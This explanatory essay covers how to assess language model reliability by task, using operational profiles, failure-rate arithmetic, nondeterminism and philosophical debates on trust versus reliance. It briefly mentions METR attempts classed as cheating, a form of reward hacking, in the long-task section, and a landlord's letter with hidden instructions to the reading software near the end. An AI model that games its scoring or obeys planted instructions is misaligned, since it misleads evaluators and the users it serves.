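# Reliability and trust: how to assess which tasks a language model can be relied on to do

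## What a language model does and why its reliability varies by task

A language model is a computer system that answers a prompt by producing text one short piece at a time, usually with some randomness. Products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and people use them to summarise documents, draft letters, work out sums and check whether a statement is true. Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system does what its users require, without failure, over stated future use under stated conditions. By that definition, a model has a different reliability for each task, and the differences can be very large.

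Most people ask whether they can trust a model. Philosophers dispute whether "trust" is the right word for a machine, but we can measure how often a model gets a tenant's rent arrears wrong without settling that. The error rate depends on who is asking and what they ask for, so a rate measured among programmers may be a poor guide for a housing charity.

### How a model produces an answer

Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model is a very large mathematical function that takes all the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A sampling program picks one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. This repeats until the program picks a token that marks the end of the answer.

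Suppose the text so far is "The tenant must give", and the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "two", 0.3 to "one" and 0.1 to everything else. The answer will continue with "two", perhaps as "two months' notice", in about six runs out of ten, and with "one" in about three. The model does not look up the tenancy agreement in this step. If the agreement is in the prompt, its wording will usually shift the probabilities strongly towards the right figure. If it is missing, the probabilities reflect only patterns learned in training. The sentence is equally fluent in both cases, so a reader often cannot spot an error from the prose alone.

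Training sets the probabilities. Developers first adjust the function's billions of internal numbers so that it predicts the next token in a huge collection of text. They then adjust the numbers further so that it produces answers that people rate highly or that a program can verify. Many recent models, called reasoning models, also write out a long stretch of working before they answer, though they produce this working token by token like any other text.

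### Why the same prompt can give different answers

Sampling is the main reason identical prompts can give different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most probable token, so identical prompts should in theory give identical answers.

In practice, language models often give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports a test in which engineers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at that setting. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. They first differed at the next token, where 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens,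 New York" and 8 as "New York City".

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. A computer gets 0 for (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰, because rounding removes the 0.1 from the first sum, but it gets 0.1 for 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰). A server handles requests from many people in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The answer one person gets therefore depends slightly on how busy the server is. When the Thinking Machines engineers rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were identical. On a speed test with a smaller model, the faster version of their routines took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software.

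*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 conference paper, shows that changing the number or version of the graphics processors can also alter a model's responses significantly. Reasoning models are affected most, because a tiny rounding difference early in the reasoning can change the steps that follow and the final answer.

Answers can vary in this way without being wrong. All 1,000 Feynman answers had the birthplace right, because Queens is part of New York City. A model can also give the same wrong answer every time. Assessing reliability requires finding out how often the variation changes a right answer to a wrong one, which a single trial cannot show.

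### What changes when a model can use tools

A plain chatbot only returns text. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, contrasts it with "agentic" tools, which can search, inspect files, run commands and create documents, so people delegate multi-step tasks to them. To take one of these actions, the model writes a request in a fixed format, such as a search query or a few lines of code. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. An agent is a system that repeats this loop to pursue a goal.

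Giving a language model tools removes some failures and introduces others. Code does arithmetic exactly, so a benefit calculation no longer depends on the model predicting the right digits, but the model still has to pick the right income figure and the right rule. A search can return this year's rules or a page that went out of date in 2019. If an agent can send a letter as well as write it, a mistake can take effect before anyone has read the letter.

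Long tasks are harder to complete reliably because every step has to go right. If a task has ten steps and each independently succeeds 95% of the time, the whole task succeeds 0.95¹⁰ of the time, or about 60%. The personal essay *On Jaggedness* points out that one task with a low success rate is enough to spoil an otherwise capable sequence. If nine steps each succeed 99% of the time and the tenth succeeds 25% of the time, the whole task succeeds about 23% of the time. Real agents can do better than these estimates if they notice a failed step and try again, or worse if an unnoticed early mistake makes every later step harder.

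### Why success at a hard task does not imply success at an easy one

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November 2026, estimates how often agents used by the company's own researchers succeed without human intervention. "Jagged frontier" is a common metaphor for ability that is high at one task and low at a neighbouring one. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching for problems in training runs, the long computations that produce a model, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers. The estimates cover 1 August to 18 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

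A September report with the same main title, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), describes how OpenAI judged success. OpenAI used an AI agent, which it called an agentic classifier, to sort pieces of work by outcome. It counted only tasks whose outcomes it could determine. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison of March with October, so the September description may not fully apply to the later figures.

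Excluding tasks with uncertain outcomes could distort a success rate. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 100 tasks were uncertain. A 79% success rate for monitoring among the other 80 means about 63 successes, so the rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 63% to 83%, depending on how the uncertain 20 went. The same calculation gives 20% to 40% for serving code. The two ranges would meet only if more than a third of the tasks were uncertain and nearly all of those went badly for monitoring and well for serving code. The exclusions alone are unlikely to explain the gap, though a classifier that judged one kind of work much less accurately than the other still might.

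A task counted as successful may also have involved human help. In September, OpenAI reported that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The November estimates count only unaided success. Udinmwen (2026) writes in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents failed 75% of the inference coding tasks, which probably overstates the failure rate, since some of those tasks may have succeeded after a researcher helped.

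Reliability depends on a task's length as well as its type. In October, agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided, up from 23% and 13% in March. Better models may explain the rise, but The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that better delegation may also explain it. For example, a researcher who learns that agents write poor serving code can stop asking for it, which raises the average success rate without any change in the model.

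Someone who can solve differential equations can almost certainly add, because she learned to add on the way. A language model gets its abilities from text and from whatever its developers rewarded in training, and it can acquire a harder skill without mastering the easier one. Its performance can vary widely even within a single subject. In December 2025 OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 on FrontierScience, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models). GPT-5.2 scored 77% on questions in the style of science olympiads and 25% on questions in the style of real research. Newer models have since replaced it, but the scores show how little an exam result may reveal about performance on related work. Models also make small mistakes in advanced work. The Rundown AI reported that in October 2026 OpenAI withdrew three mathematical manuscripts by an internal model because of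 a sign error, one day after releasing them.

Tasks also differ in how often the model must succeed. If a model fails to prove a theorem 999 times and a proof checker confirms the thousandth attempt, the theorem is proved. An office that sends out the first answer it gets needs that answer to be right nearly every time. The relevant measure for that office is pass@1, the share of single attempts that succeed. News that a model has solved a famous problem gives almost no information about pass@1, because reports seldom mention the failed attempts. OpenAI acknowledged this limit when it published examples of scientists working with the earlier model GPT-5, calling them "curated illustrations" and warning that they were not a systematic sample.

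### Counting failures in an advice office

An invented housing advice office uses a model to produce 1,000 outputs a month: 500 summaries of tenants' documents, 300 draft letters to landlords and councils, 100 benefit calculations and 100 claim checks, in which the model classifies a statement such as "the landlord can end this tenancy with a month's notice" as true or false. The model fails at 4% of the summaries, 6% of the letters, 3% of the calculations and 12% of the claim checks. These illustrative figures give 20 + 18 + 3 + 12 = 53 failures a month, an average failure rate of 5.3%. That average is less than half the rate for claim checks and nearly double the rate for calculations.

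A model fails a task when its output does not meet the stated requirement, so changing the requirement can greatly change the failure rate. METR, a nonprofit research group that tests AI systems, estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate drops to half. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours when attempts METR classed as cheating counted as failures. When the same attempts counted as successes, the estimate was more than 270 hours, which is beyond the range where METR considers the test reliable.

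Companies' definitions differ too. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026. The Rundown AI explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. OpenAI's 46% counts tasks that agents finished without human intervention, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

The judge is the person, rule or model that applies the definition of failure to decide whether an output failed. Software engineers call it an oracle. Judges miss errors and raise false alarms. The detection rate is the share of real errors that a judge catches, and the false alarm rate is the share of good items that it wrongly flags.

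Suppose a caseworker reviews her office's 500 summaries, of which 20 are bad and 480 are good. She flags 15 of the bad ones, a detection rate of 75%, and 24 of the good ones, a false alarm rate of 5%. Most of her 39 flags are therefore on good summaries, because good summaries outnumber bad ones by 24 to 1. If the office counted every flagged summary as bad, it would estimate a failure rate of 7.8%, when the true rate is 4%. Judging a reviewer requires both the detection rate and the false alarm rate, since someone who flagged every summary would catch every error without helping the office tell good summaries from bad ones.

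This work produces a reliability profile, a table in which each row gives a task, the system's failure rate on it, the uncertainty in that rate, the severity of the failures, and the conditions of the test, including the users and date. The office's row for summaries might record that its caseworkers tested 300 summaries in November 2026 and found 12 failures, or 4%, that the true rate probably lies between about 2% and 7%, and that the worst failure left out a court deadline. The date matters because a provider can change the model behind a product without changing the product's name, and because estimates can change quickly. OpenAI's estimate for two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, whatever the mix of reasons.

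## How trusting a system differs from relying on it

To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will do what is needed. People rely on buses and phone batteries as well as on each other. In 1986 the philosopher Annette Baier described trust as a kind of reliance that someone can betray, so we can trust people but not objects. If a caseworker asks a colleague to file a tenant's court papers by Friday, and he promises to but goes home without filing them, she can reasonably feel betrayed and expect an apology. If the office sprinklers fail in a fire, she may be just as upset, but it would make no sense to expect an apology from them.

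People can also rely on each other without trust. In Baier's best-known example, the people of Königsberg timed part of their day by Immanuel Kant's regular walk. If he had stayed at home, they might have been late, but he had promised them nothing. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) describes a burglar who has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday for a month and relies on her to do it again. Nobody would ordinarily say that he trusts her, though his prediction may be excellent.

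A failure rate is also a record of past behaviour, so on this view no failure rate, however low, could show that a language model deserves trust. How much that matters depends on what trust adds to reliance, which philosophers disagree about.

### What trust adds to reliance

Baier held that trusting someone means relying on their goodwill. We trust a doctor when we rely on her caring about how we fare, rather than on her habits or her fear of a lawsuit. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, cites a counterexample from the philosopher Onora O'Neill, in which a patient may trust a doctor purely for her professionalism, without expecting any goodwill. Language models often produce sentences such as "I want to help you keep your home", but these are weak evidence of goodwill, because training on people's ratings would make them likely whether or not the model cared about anyone.

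The political scientist Russell Hardin proposed that trust is "encapsulated interest", meaning that I trust you if I believe you take my interests into account because they are mine. Hatherley quotes Hardin's remark that he would not, in the usual sense, trust "a fully programmed automaton", even one programmed to discover and try to serve his interests, though he might come to rely on it heavily. Developers train a language model instead of programming its answers line by line, but Hardin's objection still applies unless the model has interests of its own that could include someone else's.

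On Katherine Hawley's account, to trust someone to do something is to believe that she has a commitment to do it and to rely on her to meet that commitment. This does not require goodwill. In an example from *Foundation models for research* (Bruynseels, Asveld and van den Hoven, 2025), passengers trust a pilot to fly them safely because she took on that commitment with the job, whether or not she cares about them. To distrust her is to believe that she has the commitment but choose not to rely on her to meet it. Where there is no commitment, as with Kant's walk, neither trust nor distrust applies.

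A model can write "I will check every date", but this is a commitment only if a model can take on obligations. If it cannot, the only relevant commitments are the company's. Some computer scientists have adapted Hawley's idea on that basis. They treat the functions that developers say a system will perform as a kind of contract, and call the system trustworthy if it performs them in its intended setting. This is close to the engineer's definition of reliability.

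Nguyen describes a kind of trust that people can have in objects. Trusting something in this sense means relying on it without questioning whether it will work. We walk on firm ground while thinking of other things. We check each step when we cross a muddy field full of gopher holes, so we still rely on the ground but no longer trust it. This trust comes in degrees because it is a disposition not to question, which can be strong or weak. Nguyen argues that people can even feel betrayed by a climbing rope or a failing memory, because they had come to treat it as part of themselves.

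A caseworker trusts a summarising tool in Nguyen's sense when she forwards its summaries without opening the originals. This habit may or may not be wise, since how much she trusts a tool need not match how good it is. Nguyen does not intend this account to replace the others, so someone can accept it and still think that trust between people requires goodwill or commitment.

### Whether people can trust AI at all

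*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that AI is not something anyone can trust. It sorts the main accounts of trust into three groups. Affective accounts, such as Baier's, require emotions, which AI lacks. Normative accounts require the trusted party to be able to bear responsibility, which AI cannot do. Rational accounts require only good grounds for predicting behaviour. AI meets that requirement, but Ryan argues that rational accounts describe reliance rather than trust.

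Hatherley reaches the same conclusion and gives an example. If an AI system misdiagnoses a patient who then dies, we look for someone to blame among the designers, the clinician and the hospital. Blaming the system would be misguided. Hatherley therefore prefers the phrase "reliable AI" to "trustworthy AI". Ryan adds a practical worry that calling machines trustworthy diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use them.

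Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, argues that an informant whom we trust as a person must at least believe what she tells us. Pritchard borrows the case of a creationist who teaches evolution accurately because her job requires it. Her pupils can rely on what she teaches, but a pupil who found out that she didn't believe it might well feel betrayed. Pritchard argues that generative AI has no beliefs, so it belongs with thermometers rather than with informants, honest or dishonest. The argument assumes that these systems do not understand what they produce, which Pritchard acknowledges some researchers reject. This kind of trust may also matter little to accuracy, since the pupils in the example learned correct biology from a teacher who didn't believe it.

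In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, Durán and Pozzi (2025) survey the replies and find difficulties with each. Some philosophers attribute a thin kind of agency to AI, comparing it to the Berlin key, which helps enforce a rule because its owner cannot take it out of the lock without locking the door. Durán and Pozzi doubt that agency this thin is enough for responsibility. Philip Nickel holds that a doctor trusts a diagnostic system when she gives it discretion over a question and expects it to work as it should, and that the developers have the duty to make it work. But then the doctor may really be trusting the developers. Margit Sutrop thinks this is true of all trust in AI.

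Another reply appeals to ordinary speech. Viehoff (2023) points out in *Making Trust Safe for AI?* that people say they trust Google Maps to find the fastest route, or that they don't trust a robot vacuum cleaner to clean properly. Followers of Baier have to treat such remarks as metaphors or mistakes. Usage alone cannot settle the matter, because people also say that a laptop "loves" to crash without meaning it literally.

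Viehoff therefore treats the dispute as conceptual engineering, asking which concept of trust would serve us best instead of which one our words already express. A good concept should separate trust from reliance, help to explain why people act and cooperate as they do, fit the feelings that follow a failure, and make sense of distrust. Viehoff compares a concept that covers only agents with one that also covers objects, and finds neither clearly better as long as everyone understands which one is in use. The wider concept oddly implies that the people of Königsberg trusted Kant once they stopped wondering whether he would appear, while the narrower one makes it hard to distinguish using a tool warily from building it into one's life.

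In practice people may mix the two concepts. Critics fear that someone who calls a chatbot trustworthy will also assume that it means well. Viehoff, however, cites an experiment in which people who were willing to judge AI agents as trustworthy or not were no more likely to hold them fully morally responsible. The narrow concept also has a drawback. If trust applies only to agents, so does distrust, and a company could answer a complaint about its product by saying that distrust is a category mistake and that the customer could only have declined to rely on it. Declining to rely on something is weaker than distrusting it, since someone who has no use for a benefits calculator doesn't rely on one but has nothing against it.

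Followers of Baier can reply that the customer should distrust the company. That seems right if the company misled her. If it was honest and the model is bad at claim checks, "unreliable" already describes the problem. Viehoff's argument is strongest when customers cannot tell which situation they are in.

### Trust in human-factors research

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, distinguish trust from reliance. *Trust in Automation*, an influential 2004 article by John Lee and Katrina See, treats trust as an attitude, roughly a person's expectation that a machine will help her reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is a behaviour, such as letting an autopilot steer. Trust makes reliance more likely, but workload and time pressure affect reliance too.

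This conflicts with the philosophers' usage. A caseworker might think highly of the summarising tool while her manager forbids her to use it. In the human-factors sense, she trusts the tool but does not rely on it. A philosopher who defines trust as reliance plus something more would say she does not trust it, because she does not rely on it. The two groups also disagree about what people can trust. A researcher can use a questionnaire to measure a pilot's trust in an autopilot without assuming that the pilot thinks it has goodwill. When a human-factors paper reports that users' trust in a chatbot rose, many philosophers would say only that the users' confidence in it rose.

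*Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Ferrario, 2025) quotes Lee and See's definition of calibration: "the correspondence between a person's trust in the automation and the automation's capabilities". If an office's model summarises better than it checks claims, a caseworker with well-calibrated trust expects more from it when it summarises. The calibration of the model itself is different, and refers to how closely the confidence stated in its answers matches the share of those answers that are right.

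Ferrario treats trust as a measurable property of reliance and rejects the idea that it is reliance plus something extra. On this account, all reliance involves some degree of trust. Other things being equal, the less someone monitors a system while relying on it, the more they trust it. Trust also rises with their confidence that the system will succeed.

Ferrario gives the example of Bob, a lung specialist who uses an AI system to look for COVID-19 on X-rays. Bob and his colleagues use it equally well, accepting its prediction when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong, which Ferrario calls appropriate reliance. But Bob keeps rereading the documentation, interrupts other doctors for second opinions and has an engineer build him a special interface. His reliance is less efficient than theirs, so on Ferrario's account he trusts the system less. Ferrario also holds that reliance should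 be calibrated, meaning that it results from a correct assessment of what the system can do.

One advantage of this proposal is that an office can count checks. Suppose two caseworkers are equally confident in the model and each has 250 summaries. The one who opens the original for 25 of them shows more trust than the one who opens it for 200. Whether she is right to trust the model more depends on how often the summaries fail and how much harm the failures do.

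The proposal also has weaknesses. Durán and Pozzi question a related account, in which trust begins when monitoring stops. People seem to rely on many things without monitoring them, so it is unclear why ending the monitoring should turn reliance into trust. Ferrario acknowledges that researchers have not yet tested the quantitative model systematically.

### Relying on the tool and trusting the company

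Bruynseels and colleagues would speak of trusting people and organisations, but only of relying on AI models, to keep it clear who is responsible when something goes wrong. This fits Hardin's and Hawley's accounts of trust fairly well, since a company can have an interest in keeping its customers and can make commitments to them.

Someone who trusts a company still needs evidence about its product. Nguyen points out that a climber with an old rope needs to know what has happened to that rope, which she cannot learn from the manufacturer's good intentions. Even the people who build machine-learning systems do not fully understand how they work, so an honest developer may be unable to foresee a failure.

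Each question therefore needs different evidence. Tests of outputs can show how often a model gets a tenant's rent arrears wrong. To judge the company, the office would look at whether it protects tenants' data, publishes accurate test results and announces changes to the model. The answer to either question can be good when the other is bad. For example, an honest company can sell a model that gets 12% of claim checks wrong.

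Relying on a product also involves trust, because the company can replace the model behind it. Unless the office constantly repeats its tests, it has to trust the company to announce such changes.

### Whether a track record is enough

Nobody can yet trace in full how a large language model arrives at a particular answer. Philosophers call such a system opaque, and they disagree about whether a good record can justify trust in it. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, responds to an exchange between Baron and Fan on this question. Baron holds that we can appropriately trust an opaque AI system if we have a sound inductive basis, meaning good grounds for expecting its past performance to continue. Fan holds that opacity rules out such trust. Robertson concludes that Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows.

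Explanations would help if they were accurate, but someone has to check them, and Durán and Pozzi describe how this leads to a regress. Researchers often explain an opaque system with a simpler program meant to show how the system reached its output. That program may also be biased or incomplete, so they need grounds for believing it, and using another program to explain it would raise the same doubt. At some point they have to accept a method because it has worked.

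Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that yields mostly true beliefs. The philosopher Alvin Goldman set out the classic version in 1979. On this view, a woman with good eyesight who sees a bus coming is justified in believing that it is coming, even if she has no idea how vision works. Durán and Pozzi discuss a version for computers, called computational reliabilism, in which someone can justify believing a system's output without explaining how the system works. The grounds for believing it include technical tests, the scientific knowledge built into the system, and other researchers' scrutiny of its results.

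They object that a generally reliable medical system might miss one patient's cancer, and that it is unclear whether doctors would then still be entitled to rely on it. They also object that assessors seldom have every relevant indicator, so they can give too much weight to the few they do have.

Ferrario, in *Through the Sands of Time*, applies reliabilism to the assessment itself, so that confidence in a system is justified only if it comes from a method that tends to get such judgements right. Most of the summaries the caseworker flagged when she reviewed the office's work were good, so if the office counted her flags as failures, its belief about the model would be unjustified, however good the model was.

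Reliabilism also faces the generality problem, which Earl Conee and Richard Feldman set out in a 1998 paper. The process that produces any belief belongs to many types at once, each with its own success rate, and the theory does not specify which rate counts.

Suppose the office's model marks as false the claim that a landlord can end a particular tenancy with a month's notice. The caseworker did not include the tenancy agreement in the prompt. The table shows four classes that include this answer, with illustrative figures for a year.

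| Class of output | Outputs | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the model produces for the office | 12,000 | 636 | 5.3% |
| Claim checks | 1,200 | 144 | 12% |
| Claim checks about notice periods | 400 | 24 | 6% |
| Claim checks about notice periods without the agreement in the prompt | 100 | 18 | 18% |

Suppose the office lets caseworkers use answers without verifying them when the failure rate is below 10%. This answer qualifies if it is classed as a check on a notice period, but not if it is classed as a claim check. It clearly does not qualify once the missing agreement is considered. The other 300 checks on notice periods, which did include the agreement, produced only 6 failures, or 2%. If the office used the average over all 400, it would be too cautious about those 300 and not cautious enough about the 100 without the agreement.

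Dividing the classes further does not remove the problem. The narrowest possible class contains only this answer, so its failure rate is either 0% or 100%, and the office could tell which only if it already knew whether the landlord can give a month's notice. Philosophers have not agreed on a rule for picking the right class, but an assessor needs only a useful prediction, not a complete theory of justification. She can look for features, such as the missing agreement, that caseworkers can see before they use an answer and that make a large difference to the failure rate.

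The problem also affects the dispute between Baron and Fan. A good record on answers given with the agreement in the prompt is not a sound inductive basis for relying on answers given without it. Because the model is opaque, nobody can find every relevant difference between cases by inspection alone. That is a reason to test more kinds of cases, but a track record still has some value.

### What a failure rate leaves open

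Ryan and Hatherley accept that people can rely on AI, and Durán and Pozzi find that every defender of trust in AI also requires some form of reliability. A failure rate is therefore useful to both sides, though even an accurate one leaves some questions unanswered.

Pritchard argues that a reliable source can still be unsafe, meaning that it could easily have gone wrong. Few people would trust a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail on every jump. Pritchard thinks generative AI resembles this parachute, because it is usually accurate but can easily fabricate a fact or a source. Believing something only because a model produced it therefore does not give a person knowledge, though they can gain it by checking the model's answers independently.

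But "generative AI" is a broad class, and the generality problem applies here too. A model might easily go wrong when it recalls a court case from training and only rarely when it copies a date from a letter in the prompt. Pritchard's distinction is still useful, because a small change in the wording of a question can turn a right answer into a wrong one, and a score based on the original wording won't show that weakness.

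A failure rate also gives little guidance about situations unlike those in the test. We often predict what people will do in new situations by judging their motives. If a caseworker knows that her colleague cares about tenants, she can expect him to ring her before he sends a letter that might get someone evicted, even if nothing like it has come up before. Such judgements can be badly wrong. Durán and Pozzi mention a woman who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without medical qualifications. Her patients very likely trusted her.

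An assessor usually has much weaker grounds for making this kind of judgement about a language model. The office's 12 failures in 300 summaries are good evidence about similar summaries, but not about what the model would do if it could send email, or if a landlord's letter contained hidden instructions to the software reading it. The office would need to test those situations or have a person approve each action before allowing either.

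## State the claim and decide what counts as failure

The advice office's 12 failures in 300 summaries are evidence of how reliable the model is for its own caseworkers, with their documents and their idea of a bad summary. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) argues that reliability is a property of a model as used by particular people, not of the model alone. An assessor therefore has to decide who the users are, what they ask for and what counts as a failure before testing.

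Software engineers have reasoned this way for decades. An ordinary faulty program fails only when an input triggers the fault, so one user may hit it every day while another, running an identical copy, never does. Language models add randomness and sensitivity to wording, which makes failures harder to model, but Zhao argues that the definition of reliability can stay the same.

### Hunting for faults and estimating failure rates

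In debug testing, testers look for faults so that developers can fix them, and they pick the cases most likely to cause trouble. In acceptance testing, they estimate how often the system will fail in real use, so they need cases that resemble real use. Zhao compares the two to a driving instructor, who makes a learner repeat the manoeuvres she is bad at, and an examiner, who follows a set protocol to decide whether she can drive.

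The number of faults in a system is a poor guide to how often it fails. In Edward Adams's 1984 study of nine large IBM software products, about a third of the faults that users had run into would each surface, on average, about once in 5,000 years of use. Zhao calculates that removing 100 such faults prevents 100/5,000 = 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that surfaces every five years prevents 0.2 failures a year, ten times as many.

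Suppose the advice office tests its model on 50 ordinary documents and 50 hard ones, such as blurred scans and leases with handwritten changes. The model fails on 11 of the hard documents (22%) and 1 of the ordinary ones (2%). The raw failure rate is 12%, but only a tenth of the documents in the office's real work are hard. Weighting the two rates by their real shares gives 0.1 × 22% + 0.9 × 2% = 4%. The office can therefore use one set of tests for both aims, as long as it knows how common each kind of document is. Weighting cannot make up for cases that the test left out. If none of the 100 documents was in Polish, the result gives no direct evidence about Polish documents.

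Many public benchmarks are closer to debug testing, because their makers choose difficult tasks that separate strong models from weak ones. They are useful for comparing models, but a score of 70% on hard questions does not mean that 30% of an office's requests will fail.

### The parts of a claim

Zhao gives a sample claim about an invented customer-support service. The model reads a customer's account summary and the company's policies, answers questions about bills and can recommend passing a case to a person, but it cannot change an account. The company should accept the service only if it is 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of conversations about billing disputes will end in a serious failure. The table sets out the parts of this claim beside a similar one for the advice office. All figures are illustrative.

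| Part | Billing disputes | Advice office |
|---|---|---|
| Population | The company's customers, with their usual mix of disputes | The office's caseworkers, with the whole document in the prompt |
| Unit | One conversation, up to an answer, a handover, abandonment or a turn limit | One summary, produced in a new chat |
| Severity | Grade 3 or worse, such as materially wrong advice, disclosing private details or falsely reporting that the dispute is resolved | Grade 3 or worse on the office's own scale |
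| Threshold | Below 2.5% | Below 2% |
| Confidence | 95%, one-sided | 95%, one-sided |
| Version | A named version of the whole service | The model, instructions and settings in use in November 2026 |

The failure rate can depend heavily on the unit being counted. If each reply has a 0.5% chance of a serious failure and a conversation has five replies, about 2.5% of conversations will contain one. A supplier could truthfully advertise either figure. The claim also has to specify how to score a conversation that the customer abandons, since she may have found her answer or given up.

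The threshold is the highest failure rate the company is willing to accept, and the confidence level is how strong the evidence has to be. Zhao imagines a test that gives an estimate of 1.8% with an upper bound of 2.9%. The estimate is below the 2.5% threshold, but the bound is above it, so the company should not accept the service on this evidence. The true rate may still be below 2.5%, and a larger test might show that it is.

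The "version" of a service includes the model's name, the standing instructions, the randomness settings, the documents it can search and any filters on its output. A change to any of these can make the old result out of date. The assessor should record the versions of the failure rule and the judge separately, because a stricter judge raises the measured failure rate even if the service has not changed.

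Reliability in this sense does not cover deliberate attacks. The claim assumes that requests arrive in roughly their usual proportions, but an attacker picks whichever request works. Security therefore needs a separate test.

### Operational profiles

An operational profile is the mix of requests that a given group of users makes, with the frequency of each. Multiplying each task's failure rate by its share of the work and adding up the results gives the overall failure rate:

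overall failure rate = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Here w is a task's share of all requests and f is the failure rate on that task. The table applies the formula to the advice office and to an invented telephone helpline, which uses the same model mostly to check claims callers have heard from their landlords.

| Task | Failure rate | Share at the advice office | Share at the helpline |
|---|---|---|---|
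| Summaries | 4% | 50% | 10% |
| Draft letters | 6% | 30% | 10% |
| Benefit calculations | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Claim checks | 12% | 10% | 70% |
| **Overall failure rate** | | **5.3%** | **9.7%** |

The model fails nearly twice as often per request at the helpline, although it is equally good at each task in both places. The mix of tasks can also change which model is better. Suppose a rival model fails at 2% of summaries, 3% of letters, 3% of calculations and 20% of claim checks. Its overall failure rate would be 4.2% at the advice office and 14.8% at the helpline, so only the advice office should switch to it.

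If one model fails less often than another at every task, it will have a lower overall failure rate under any mix of those tasks. Someone choosing between the two therefore doesn't need an operational profile, though she still needs one to predict how many failures she will see.

### HIP-LLM and the two reading tests

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents HIP-LLM, a statistical method built around the operational profile. It defines a model's reliability as the probability that the model completes a stated number of future tasks without a failure, when the tasks arrive according to a stated profile. For one task, this is 100% minus the failure rate, and it falls quickly as the number of tasks grows. The chance of ten good outputs in a row is 0.947¹⁰, or 58%, at the advice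 office and 0.903¹⁰, or 36%, at the helpline. The definition assumes that every task starts in a new chat and that one failure does not make the next more likely, so it does not suit agents whose early steps affect later ones.

HIP-LLM sorts tasks into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and divides each domain into subdomains. It assumes that subdomains in the same domain draw on similar skills, so test results in one shift the estimates for the others. Results in one domain do not affect the estimates for another. Sharing results within a domain helps when a subdomain has few tests of its own, but it is risky because a language model can be good at one task and bad at a similar one. An office with enough tests of each task would do better to rely mainly on those.

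The method is Bayesian: it starts from an assumption about the failure rate, called a prior, and updates it with test results. People can reasonably disagree about the prior, so Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use a range of priors and report the range of answers. A wide range means that the answer depends heavily on what the assessor assumed. A prior can work like a few imaginary test results added to the real ones. Suppose a caseworker has tested ten claim checks and found three failures. If she adds between one and three imaginary failures and between one and three imaginary successes, her estimate of the failure rate ranges from 4 in 14 (29%) to 6 in 14 (43%). With 300 failures in 1,000 real tests, the same priors give estimates between 30.0% and 30.2%.

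The result is clearest for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 90.9% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and 55.2% on RACE-H, a set of multiple-choice reading questions from high-school exams. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tried mixes in which RACE-H made up 10%, 51.7% and 90% of the questions. The weighted average of GPT-4o's two scores is 87% under the first mix, 72% under the second and 59% under the third. Someone who needed 80% would accept the model under the first mix and reject it under the other two. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84% on the two tests, so its average falls only from 89% under the first mix to 85% under the third.

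GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its scores are out of date. Its score of 55.2% is also suspicious. The smaller GPT-4o mini scored 82% on the same test, yet the paper's description of its own estimates for RACE-H ranks GPT-4o above GPT-4o mini. The low score could come from a fault in the scoring or reporting as easily as from poor reading by the model. The researchers also invented the mixes, because they had no records of real use. The example therefore shows how the calculation works and how much a mix can matter when scores differ this widely, but it is weak evidence about GPT-4o.

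### When nobody knows the mix

Few organisations know their operational profile precisely. Zhao acknowledges that records of use are incomplete, that privacy rules limit what a company can keep, and that users who send feedback may not be typical. The mix of tasks also changes over time. A new housing law could double the number of claim checks in a month, and caseworkers may bring the model harder questions once they like it.

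An assessor can respond by using a range of mixes. Suppose the advice office expects claim checks to make up between 10% and 30% of next year's requests, with the other tasks keeping their present proportions to each other. The overall failure rate would then be between 5.3% and 6.8%. If the office can tolerate 8%, it does not need to predict the mix more precisely. If it can tolerate only 6%, it needs to know whether claim checks will exceed about 19% of requests, which is much easier than predicting the whole mix.

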